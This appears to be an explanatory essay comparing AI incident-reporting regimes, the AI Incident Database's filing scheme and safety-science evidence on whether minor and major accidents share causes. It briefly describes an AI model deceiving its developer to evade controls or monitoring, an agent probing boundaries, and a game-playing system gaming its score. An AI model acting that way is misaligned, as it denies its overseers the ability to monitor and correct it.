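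Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, an outside expert, expects near misses to be the most valuable part of the SAFE initiative. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that breaches make headlines, while an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails "never gets published". These near misses are small failures only in the sense that they do little actual harm. SAFE focuses on security, so it would leave out minor consumer failures such as an awkward email suggestion.

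SAFE also lacks two of the features that made ASRS attractive to pilots. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is relying instead on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot supports the analogy with ASRS but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body that neither regulates the industry nor competes in it. The proposal was still open for comment in August 2026.

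Governments have been almost as slow. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment combines the two in one indicator, so it does not show how many of the six have a working channel for near misses.

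## The case for recording only serious failures

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report incidents, with thresholds far higher than those in these voluntary proposals. Hardly anyone defends such high thresholds in essays. The nearest advocates are politicians and trade associations that objected to particular bills.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large AI systems, whether or not they were used in risky settings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, reproduces his message and quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association.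 The three groups called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and wanted enforcement to focus on material failures. New York Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that her state's bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

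All three objections are to legal burdens, not to the idea that minor failures are worth knowing about, so the strongest case for ignoring small failures has to draw on other material.

### Why set the threshold high

The first argument for recording only serious failures is that failures take time to investigate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain a single failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. The cause might lie in the training data, in malicious text on a web page, or in the agent's misreading of a request. Even full access may not be enough to identify the cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several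 changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

If the number of investigators is fixed, time spent on awkward email suggestions leaves less for deaths and injuries. But the number isn't entirely fixed. New York's law, as published by the State Senate, charges large AI developers for the running costs of the office that will receive their reports, so more work could bring in more money. An office can also receive a report without investigating it. California's office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The argument is strongest where every report triggers an investigation. Elsewhere, whether minor reports crowd out serious ones is an empirical question.

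Trivial entries also make totals hard to interpret. Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of the rise came from closer media scrutiny, so it may only partly reflect an increase in harm. A count of deaths would probably depend less on media attention.

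This is a good reason not to quote the raw total, but a weaker one for leaving out small failures, because anyone can count only the severe ones if each entry has a severity rating. A high threshold for recording would also hide harm that builds up gradually. Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech, told Booth that losses of privacy and the spread of disinformation are less obvious in any single incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

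Trivial entries could also make the whole field look unserious. A legislator who opens a database and finds an entry about a camera that mistook a bald head for a football may take the other entries less seriously. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how readers react.

The legal burden of reporting is a better argument. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that reports a serious incident must promptly investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also notify the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later work on the causes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. These duties make sense after a death, but after a bad email suggestion they would be a far greater burden than the failure itself and might delay the fix.

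Penalties can also discourage candid reporting, which is why the FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite designs. They suggest a government with both goals may need two systems. A high threshold suits the system with penalties, but the learning system could still record small failures.

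The last argument is that the most serious failures may have causes that no minor failure reveals. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 describes dangers that come from a model's capabilities, such as guiding someone through making a pathogen. A model that gives such help may be doing exactly what its user wants, and a list of its clumsy email replies would give no warning of the danger. Loss of control may be different. The same analysis explains that danger with a harmless failure, in which a system playing a boat-racing game scored more points by driving in circles and crashing than by finishing the race. The committee evidently thought that a minor case could illustrate a serious risk, at least for readers new to the subject.

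### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives them as follows:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
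- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses don't count, because the event must lead to one of these outcomes. The malfunction can be ordinary. The European Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime as examples, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A breach of rights also doesn't have to be serious to meet the definition, so one that did little measurable harm could qualify.

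Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning certain breaches of EU laws that protect individuals. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

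Under the Act, therefore, potential severity largely determines which systems the duty covers, and actual severity determines which events a provider must report. A near miss in a high-risk system falls outside the duty even if it could easily have killed someone. This fits poorly with one of the European Commission's stated aims for Article 73, which is to detect risks early.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Article 73, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the new dates, even if it formally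 took effect in August.

The amendments also narrowed the high-risk category. Software can fall into this category in several ways, one of which is by being a "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty does not depend on the high-risk category. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease some of the worry about legal cost.

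### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI policy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
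- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

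The threshold varies among the four. Any bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control, and deception of the developer counts even if nobody is hurt. The deception clause is the only one that covers something like a near miss, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The clause on weights would not require a report if thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been injured, even though such a theft could be a clear warning of later harm.

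According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, in part by limiting some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, so there is not yet an official overview of what developers have reported.

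New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect the same day. Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It now covers the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law but sets a much shorter deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

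| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Harm required | Death, serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure or a breach of rights obligations | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except in cases of deception | Same as California |
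| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | 24 hours for imminent danger | 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Near misses | Excluded | Excluded, except for some deception of the developer | Same as California |
| Status in early December 2026 | High-risk rules delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

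### A wrong refund rule

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 90 days to return a coat. The real limit is 30 days, and by the time she learns this she has lost $200.

Article 73 of the AI Act would not apply, because an ordinary shop's chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Even if it were, a $200 loss would not be serious harm to property. A lawyer might argue that the false answer breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights, but the case looks more like an ordinary consumer dispute.

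In California, the chatbot might run on a frontier model whose developer would have reporting duties. But nobody was injured and nobody lost control of the model. The chatbot did mislead a customer, but the deception clause covers only deception of the developer, so the event is not a critical safety incident. It is not one in New York either.

Repeating the error wouldn't change this. If ten million customers each lost $200, the total would be $2 billion, twice California's threshold for catastrophic damage. But the losses would count only if they came from a single incident in which the model did one of the three listed things. The list includes theft by false pretence, but an honest mistake about a returns policy would not normally be theft.

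All three laws exclude the refund error, but none prohibits the shop from logging it or a public archive from adding it. Laws like these determine what companies must report, so they don't settle which failures are worth knowing about.

The policy group whose report shaped SB 53 recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. California adopted this only in part. The public can report to the state, and the law encourages developers to report on less powerful models too, but both channels are for critical safety incidents, so the refund error would not qualify for either. By contrast, Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems. A user there could take a small complaint to the company without involving the state.

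A company may also need to track minor events to comply with a rule that requires reporting only serious failures. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can start running when a developer learns enough to reasonably suspect a critical incident. The first sign might be an odd log entry, noticed before anyone knows how serious the failure is.

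## The case for a lighter record of small failures

A lighter record lets a database log small failures without investigating them. The AIID moved towards this approach because its editors had many reports that they could not accept but were reluctant to discard.

### Issues and variants

When the AIID opened to the public in November 2020, it had one category, the incident. Two years later it held more than 300 incidents and a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Nobody had documented a misidentification, so there was no harmful event to file. The editors could have counted the system's existence as a harm to privacy, but the AI would not have been the cause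 if human guards would have imposed much the same harm without it.

Their solution was the "issue", a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They took the idea from computer security, which catalogues software vulnerabilities separately from data breaches. A second category might also encourage companies to report problems. If a law penalises failure to report incidents, a company could disclose a problem before it is classified.

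The editors also expected the opposite problem, that too many events would qualify. If someone reported every misidentification at a checkpoint, each would need its own record, and the editors would soon be overwhelmed. They therefore added the "variant", an incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already on file. A variant keeps the original's number and adds a suffix, in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT.VARIANT. The namespace is the body that assigned the number. In 2022 the AIID was the only one, but the editors hoped national databases would join. The Gmail case would be AIID:17, and a variant of it might be AIID:17.3. Older citations still work because a number without a suffix means the original incident.

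### Filing a thousand wrong answers

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a thousand customers the same wrong deadline for returns. Forty of them miss the real deadline and lose money, and the other 960 never act on what it told them. (These numbers are invented.) Under the 2022 scheme and the AIID's current rules, an editor who knew all this could file the cases as follows:

1. The first documented loss becomes an incident, say AIID:5000. A news story about that customer and her later lawsuit are both reports attached to the same incident.
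2. The other 39 losses become variants, AIID:5000.1 to AIID:5000.39.
3. The 960 harmless answers do not become variants, because a variant has to be an incident in its own right. The editor could cover all 960 with one issue report or leave them out.
4. If another shop's chatbot, built on a different system, makes the same mistake, the editor creates a new incident and links the two as related.

This is far less work than a thousand full entries. American makers of medical devices can already report some repeated malfunctions in a similar way, as summaries. But the count depends partly on how the failures are reported. If a journalist exposes all 40 losses in one article, the editors may file a single incident, because their rules also allow one record for a "traceable episode". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats count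 as one incident or many as an unsettled question. Software updates make counting harder still, because a chatbot can change substantially while keeping its name, and it is then unclear whether a later error comes from "the same system".

In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues described a second use for variants. They wanted to build large collections of inputs that had led to harm, so that developers could test new systems on them. The 960 harmless answers are as useful for this as the 40 harmful ones, because a test needs only the question and the wrong answer. Requiring every variant to be a harmful event excludes most of the potential test material.

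### The 2026 threshold and Incident 17

In Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to distinguish harm from "ordinary friction". A user's annoyance or a product's failure to answer is not enough. The bar is still fairly low. A court filing that someone had to correct, an unjustified account suspension, or brief damage to a person's reputation may qualify. Editors should not set the threshold so high that only severe injury passes, or so low that every software defect does.

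The more specific rules exclude by default any errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, although an editor can make an exception if there was a concrete harmful event. Scale also can't substitute for harm, so thousands of complaints about a chatbot being offline do not count as an incident.

Under these rules, Incident 17 would probably not be admitted today, though this is an inference from the guide and the editors have not ruled on it. The case easily passes the tests for an identifiable AI system and a causal role, but it has no documented harm. Nobody is known to have sent "I love you" to a colleague by mistake, or to have been about to send it until an outside event intervened. If Google's account is right, the fault also never left testing, which is a separate ground for exclusion. Even if CSET's annotators were right that Gmail users complained, the complaints describe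 annoyance, so the case would still fail the harm test.

An editor might accept it as an issue or exclude it as a product error. The existing entry will probably stay, because the guide applies by default to new and actively revised records and discourages unplanned clean-ups of old ones.

The drawback of excluding such cases is that a designer browsing only the incidents would no longer find Incident 17, one of the few small failures whose cause and correction the developer has explained in public. A harm threshold sorts failures by the damage they did, which has little to do with how well anyone understands them. Failures caught in testing may be among the best understood, since the developer has the system at hand and no victim to attend to.

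A lighter record would mainly save editors' time, which the long but unreliable Gmail entry used poorly. A few lines naming the prototype, the behaviour, the cause and the fix, with a link to Google's own post, would have taken less work and been more useful to an engineer. That combination is a stronger argument for the lighter record than the time saved alone.

### What a small record must contain

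A short record helps find causes only if it contains the right facts. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a report on an AI agent incident should include and what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of each component, with timestamps |
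| System details | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version and what the tool lets the agent do | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned and any errors |

A feature like Smart Reply would need a much smaller record, probably just the incoming email, the three suggestions, their scores and the model version. With a few dozen such records, an engineer could see that the same phrase was ranking highly for unrelated emails.

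This information is easy to collect at the time and may be impossible to collect later. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If someone reports a minor error two months afterwards, the evidence may be gone. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation's ID to their feedback, which the company can use to find the relevant logs. That is close to an ideal light record, because the user writes a sentence and the software supplies the rest. But it works only inside the company, and the logs contain private messages, so outsiders could see at most an edited version.

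Public archives rarely have any of this, because they rely mainly on the press. Even records of serious cases can lack basic facts. In 2018 a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) coded the case for *Whose Risks Count?* from its database record and the linked articles, and had to enter the robot's maker as unknown.

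Missing details can also make different faults look alike. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that one self-driving accident may come from sudden braking and another from a misread stop sign, but published reports often lack the details to tell them apart. An editor who filed the second as a variant of the first would record a shared cause that did not exist. The press also sometimes gets the cause wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, though the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

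Small failures are also the least likely to reach an archive. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The biases at each stage multiply. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would get through, and the share is presumably lower for slow or subtle harms.

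Press reports can still support broad conclusions. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used a language model to pick out 286 workplace cases from 1,256 AIID incidents. They asked workers which traits they wanted in AI for particular tasks, such as "practical" or "imaginative". They then had the language model judge from the news coverage whether the system had shown the opposite trait, and whether the incident would have happened without it. They attributed 83% of the workplace incidents they analysed to such mismatches. A developer could learn from this that lawyers want less imaginative software, but not why a particular tool invented a court case.

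### Grouping reports automatically

Keeping a tally takes little effort only if software can match new reports to earlier ones. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* tested this on 815 AIID incidents and 3,805 reports. The software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the new report. It placed the right incident in the top three for 98.2% of reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword method.

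The figure fell to 77.2% when the software had only the report's title. This matters for light records because a one-line entry is more like a title than an article. The software did slightly better on reports with shorter descriptions than on those with longer ones, so a brief account may be enough, but "shorter" here means short for a news article. The test also used only reports that belonged to a known incident, so it doesn't show how well the software would notice that an event was new.

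Sorting a mass of reports from scratch is harder. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, trained a model to judge whether two news reports describe the same event, then used its judgements to form groups. To score the result, they matched each real incident G with a group P and measured the overlap:

S = 2|G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)

Here |G| and |P| are the numbers of reports in each, and |G ∩ P| is the number they share. If the software groups three of an incident's four reports together and leaves out the fourth, S is 6/7, or about 0.86. S averaged 0.895 on the test set, where 1 would be perfect. The software split 351 real incidents into 476 groups.

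Zhang and colleagues let a report join a group only if the model linked it to every report already there. This rule splits incidents across groups, but merging groups whenever any two reports are linked is much worse. Only about half of the pairs the model linked described the same event, and a few false links can join all the groups together. In an early experiment, merging this way produced one group of more than 260,000 reports.

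Allmendinger and colleagues made the same choice when they combined three incident databases. They told their language model to keep records apart when a match was uncertain, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule makes sense for a list of events, but missed merges do more harm in a tally of small failures, where forty complaints about one fault attract little attention if the software scatters them across ten groups.

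A larger limitation is that all three systems group reports of the same event, whereas variants are separate events with the same cause. Allmendinger and colleagues explicitly told their model not to group separate events of the same kind. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* acknowledges that similarity of wording may miss causal mechanisms. Such software would treat "I love you" and "Sent from my iPhone" as similar, though they probably need different fixes. A badly ranked email reply and a badly ranked medical recommendation might have the same cause but be described in very different words. An early-warning system would need to group failures by cause, and none of the published figures measures how well software can do that.

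### Does anyone read the second tier?

The obvious objection to a lighter record is that nobody will look at what is filed there. Researchers' use of the databases offers some evidence for this. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* dropped the AIID's issues from its data, and Allmendinger and colleagues screened hazards out of the OECD's. Zhang and colleagues found about 777,000 reports of AI risks but grouped only the roughly one third that described a concrete event. These exclusions were reasonable because the methods required specific events, but any study that begins this way will miss failures filed as issues.

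Sidhu and colleagues warn of a similar problem in company logs, where automated monitoring can produce more alerts than staff can check. But they cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that ignored minor complaints would therefore lose information its software had missed.

The objection is weaker for an archive that people consult as needed rather than read in full. The AIID lets users search issues and incidents together, and a designer who looks up email assistants before building one could benefit from an entry that no one had opened for years.

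An early-warning system does need regular readers. NASA pays analysts to read pilots' reports. An AI archive without such funding would need a rule for deciding which small records a person should review. A rising count could trigger a review, as could high potential severity, if people or software can judge severity reliably. The AIID's current rules don't meet this need because they turn an issue into an incident only when someone has been harmed or nearly harmed, and by then it may be too late for an early warning.

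## Whether minor and major accidents share causes in other industries

Safety researchers have argued since the 1930s over the common-cause hypothesis, the idea that minor and major accidents have the same causes. Their evidence comes from factories, railways, mines and air traffic, and goes back much further than any records of AI failures.

### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis that minor and major accidents share causes goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who had worked mainly in insurance. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he urged employers to look beyond serious injuries and redefined an accident as any unplanned event, whether or not it hurt anyone. From insurance claims he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually show these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the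 top. Hollnagel (2015) dates the first version to 1929 and notes that its text implied that all three outcomes come about in the same way.

*Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a paper on mining safety, points out that researchers have no access to the original data behind the numbers and don't know whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry.

Heinrich's evidence about causes was separate from his ratio. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tests the shared-cause hypothesis, describes how Heinrich sorted 50,000 accidents under headings such as "faulty instruction" and "poor discipline". He found much the same mix of causes among major, minor and no-injury accidents. But he allowed only one cause per accident, apparently chose them all himself, and reported no check on whether others would have chosen the same ones. Later editions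 of his book dropped the comparison without explanation. The 1980 edition, co-authored with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, even states that severe and minor injuries have different causes.

Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, later produced a bigger triangle from 1,753,498 accident reports filed by 297 companies. For each serious injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents with no visible harm. Bird concluded that it was foolish to concentrate on the rare serious injuries when there were 630 incidents to learn from in which no one was injured.

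Other researchers got different numbers, such as the 70,000 near accidents for every death in a West German study cited by Wright. The layers also differ between accounts. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, describe the lowest layer of Bird's triangle as 600 unsafe acts, although an unsafe act is not the same as an incident.

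### Three claims in one triangle

People who cite the triangle may mean that minor and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio, that they have the same causes, or that preventing minor accidents prevents major ones. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

The fixed ratio has the least support. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 28 months of workplace accidents across all industries in Chile, whose results did not match Heinrich's numbers. There is little reason to expect a match, since even according to the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, an office worker and a steel erector would not have the same ratio.

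Wright argues that the ratio has no bearing on causes. In her example of a railway level crossing, a collision may happen because a driver tried to beat the train, fell asleep or saw no warning light. Its severity depends on other things, such as the train's speed and the number of passengers. The same cause can therefore lead to a dented bumper or many deaths, in proportions that vary between crossings.

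Whether preventing minor accidents prevents major ones depends on which minor accidents a company prevents. Suppose a factory has two hazards (the numbers are invented):

| Hazard | Events per year | Chance that an event is serious | Serious accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips and falls | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Gas leaks | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

If the factory halves its trips and falls, total events drop by almost 50%, from 1,010 to 510, but serious accidents drop by only 25%, from 2 to 1.5. Halving the gas leaks would prevent just as many serious accidents while barely changing the total. A manager who watched only the total would think that only the first programme had worked.

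In some accident statistics, minor accidents have fallen faster than serious ones. Li, Yao and colleagues report that non-fatal accidents in the United States fell by 51% over a decade, while fatal ones fell by 25.5%. The 1980 edition reports that over an earlier 40-year period, injury frequency fell by 80% and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Petersen took the gap as evidence against shared causes. Wright replied that the two rates look related because they fell so far together. The figures don't establish either conclusion, since safety may have improved across the board.

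### Comparing causes directly

A test of whether minor and major accidents share causes has to compare their causes. Wright reviewed the published tests and found that most had compared something else. At a Shell site in Deer Park, Texas, for example, researchers compared 6,435 minor injuries with 408 major ones and found that similar shares of each had happened during the same activities. Assembling or dismantling equipment accounted for 28% of the minor injuries and 29% of the major ones. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the two have identical causes, but knowing that someone was assembling equipment doesn't explain what went wrong.

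For her own test, Wright collected 240 incidents from one British railway company: 17 in which someone was injured or killed, 25 that caused damage and 198 near misses. She classified their causes using a list of 21, ranging from lapses of attention to poor procedures and workplace culture, and assigned 750 causes in total, counting repeats. She then checked whether each cause made up a similar share of those assigned at each level of severity.

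Wright found no statistically significant difference for 18 of the 21 causes. The other three causes were more common in the incidents with deaths or injuries than in the near misses. These were inadequate training, inadequate procedures and "knowledge-based errors" (mistakes people make when they have to work out what to do). She called the result "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

A test on 17 serious incidents could easily miss real differences. Wright also set a strict standard for significance, to avoid false alarms from running many comparisons. This is normal practice, but it makes differences harder to detect, and here a finding of no difference counts in favour of the hypothesis. She sorted the 21 causes into four broad groups and found no significant difference in any of them. At the usual 5% level, the differences in two of the four groups would have been significant.

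The three differences Wright found could also come partly from how the incidents were investigated. Formal inquiries examined the worst ones, while many near misses came from a confidential scheme in which one employee described what happened. Wright assigned an average of 4.6 causes to each incident with a death or injury and 2.9 to each near miss. She compared shares instead of raw counts to allow for this, but that can't fully solve the problem, because a train driver reporting his own near miss may not think to mention that his training was poor, while investigators at an inquiry would ask about it.

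*Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents with near misses at one British railway company. A 2004 paper by the same pair reported consistent causes. All of this evidence is about railways, and most of it is about train drivers.

Air traffic control gives a more complicated picture. Liang Cheng, Arnaldo Valdés and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*, studied 87 cases in Spanish airspace in which commercial aircraft came too close to each other. Investigators had rated 14 of them "serious" and 73 "major", the next level down. The study separated underlying causes from the failures through which they acted, and found three patterns:

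- Some causes appeared at only one level of severity.
- Some appeared at both levels and acted through the same failure. When controllers did not catch a pilot's mistake in repeating an instruction, for example, communication between them broke down in serious and major incidents alike.
- Some appeared at both levels but acted through different failures. Blocked radio communication was one of these.

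The last pattern makes it harder to learn from small events. If one cause can act through several failures, an airline or a control centre that fixes the failure it saw in a lesser incident may not stop the same cause from leading to a worse one through a different failure. Liang Cheng and colleagues conclude that safety barriers should target the causes.

Their study is weaker as a test of the hypothesis. A few causes turned up only in the serious incidents, which the triangle does not predict. The researchers attributed this to their limited sample and expected the same causes to appear among major incidents if the sample included, for example, military flights. They may be right, but their explanation assumes the theory they were examining. They also compared two neighbouring levels near the top of the scale and had no data on minor incidents.

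Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, found some support in 16 French reports for the idea that near misses and accidents share causes, though they cautioned that the causes may be connected differently in each. The support is indirect because all 16 reports concerned near misses.

Causes also look more similar when researchers describe them more broadly. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* (Aloisio and Marais, 2020) compared 30 major accidents, including Chernobyl, with 33 failed or troubled engineering projects, including Microsoft's Zune music player, and found that most of its 23 causes appeared in both groups. At this level a cause is something like "personnel did not properly follow up a questionable test result". Knowing that such lapses are common everywhere may help someone run an organisation,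 but nobody could have used the Zune's troubles to predict a reactor explosion. A shared cause can serve as a warning only if it is specific enough for people to know where to look.

### Whether minor events predict deaths

Researchers can also test whether workplaces with more minor events later have more deaths, without comparing the causes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, did this for 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. For each mine, they counted four kinds of event in one year and calculated how much each additional event raised the odds of a fatal accident the next year. An odds ratio of 1.08 means that each additional event raised the odds by 8%.

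| Each additional event | Odds ratio for a death the next year | After adjusting for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more of every kind of accident because more people work there for more hours, so a raw count of minor injuries partly measures a mine's size. After adjustment for size, minor injuries barely predicted major accidents.

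Events without any injury still did, and the reporting rules may help explain why. Mines have to report only certain kinds of injury-free event with high potential severity, such as explosions, floods, fires that burn for more than half an hour and unplanned roof falls. About 75% of the 22,140 injury-free events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face. Yorio and Moore note that these could easily have killed someone, and they speculate that such events have more in common with fatal accidents than ordinary injuries do.

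Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio. They estimate that it would take about 83 injury-free events to match the effect of one permanently disabling injury. But effects in this kind of model multiply, so their odds ratios imply about 25, or about 16 after the adjustment. The shape of the triangle also depended on how they divided up the injuries. With the official categories, injuries that led to no lost working days raised the odds of a death more than injuries that did. When they grouped mines by the total number of days lost, the effects followed the expected order.

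Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce deaths by reducing lesser incidents, though by an unknown amount. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because Yorio and Moore did not compare causes. A badly run mine could have many minor injuries and many deaths for separate reasons.

Oil company statistics that Wright takes from another researcher are similarly mixed. The correlation with deaths was 0.66 for injuries that made workers miss work and 0.47 for injuries that moved them to lighter duties, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The second measure depends partly on whether a manager can find the injured person other work, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous the work is.

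### Texas City

The evidence against relying on minor accidents is strongest in the chemical industry. A 1993 study that Wright cites found little or no correlation, within or between companies, between injuries that led to lost working time and accidents in which a plant leaked its contents. The safety researcher Andrew Hale found a likely reason at a Dutch chemical plant, where almost all lost-time injuries happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. Wright objects that the 1993 study counted accidents and did not compare their causes. That is true, but a company can't use its injury rate to judge the risk of an explosion if the two aren't correlated.

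BP's refinery in Texas City became the best-known example. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

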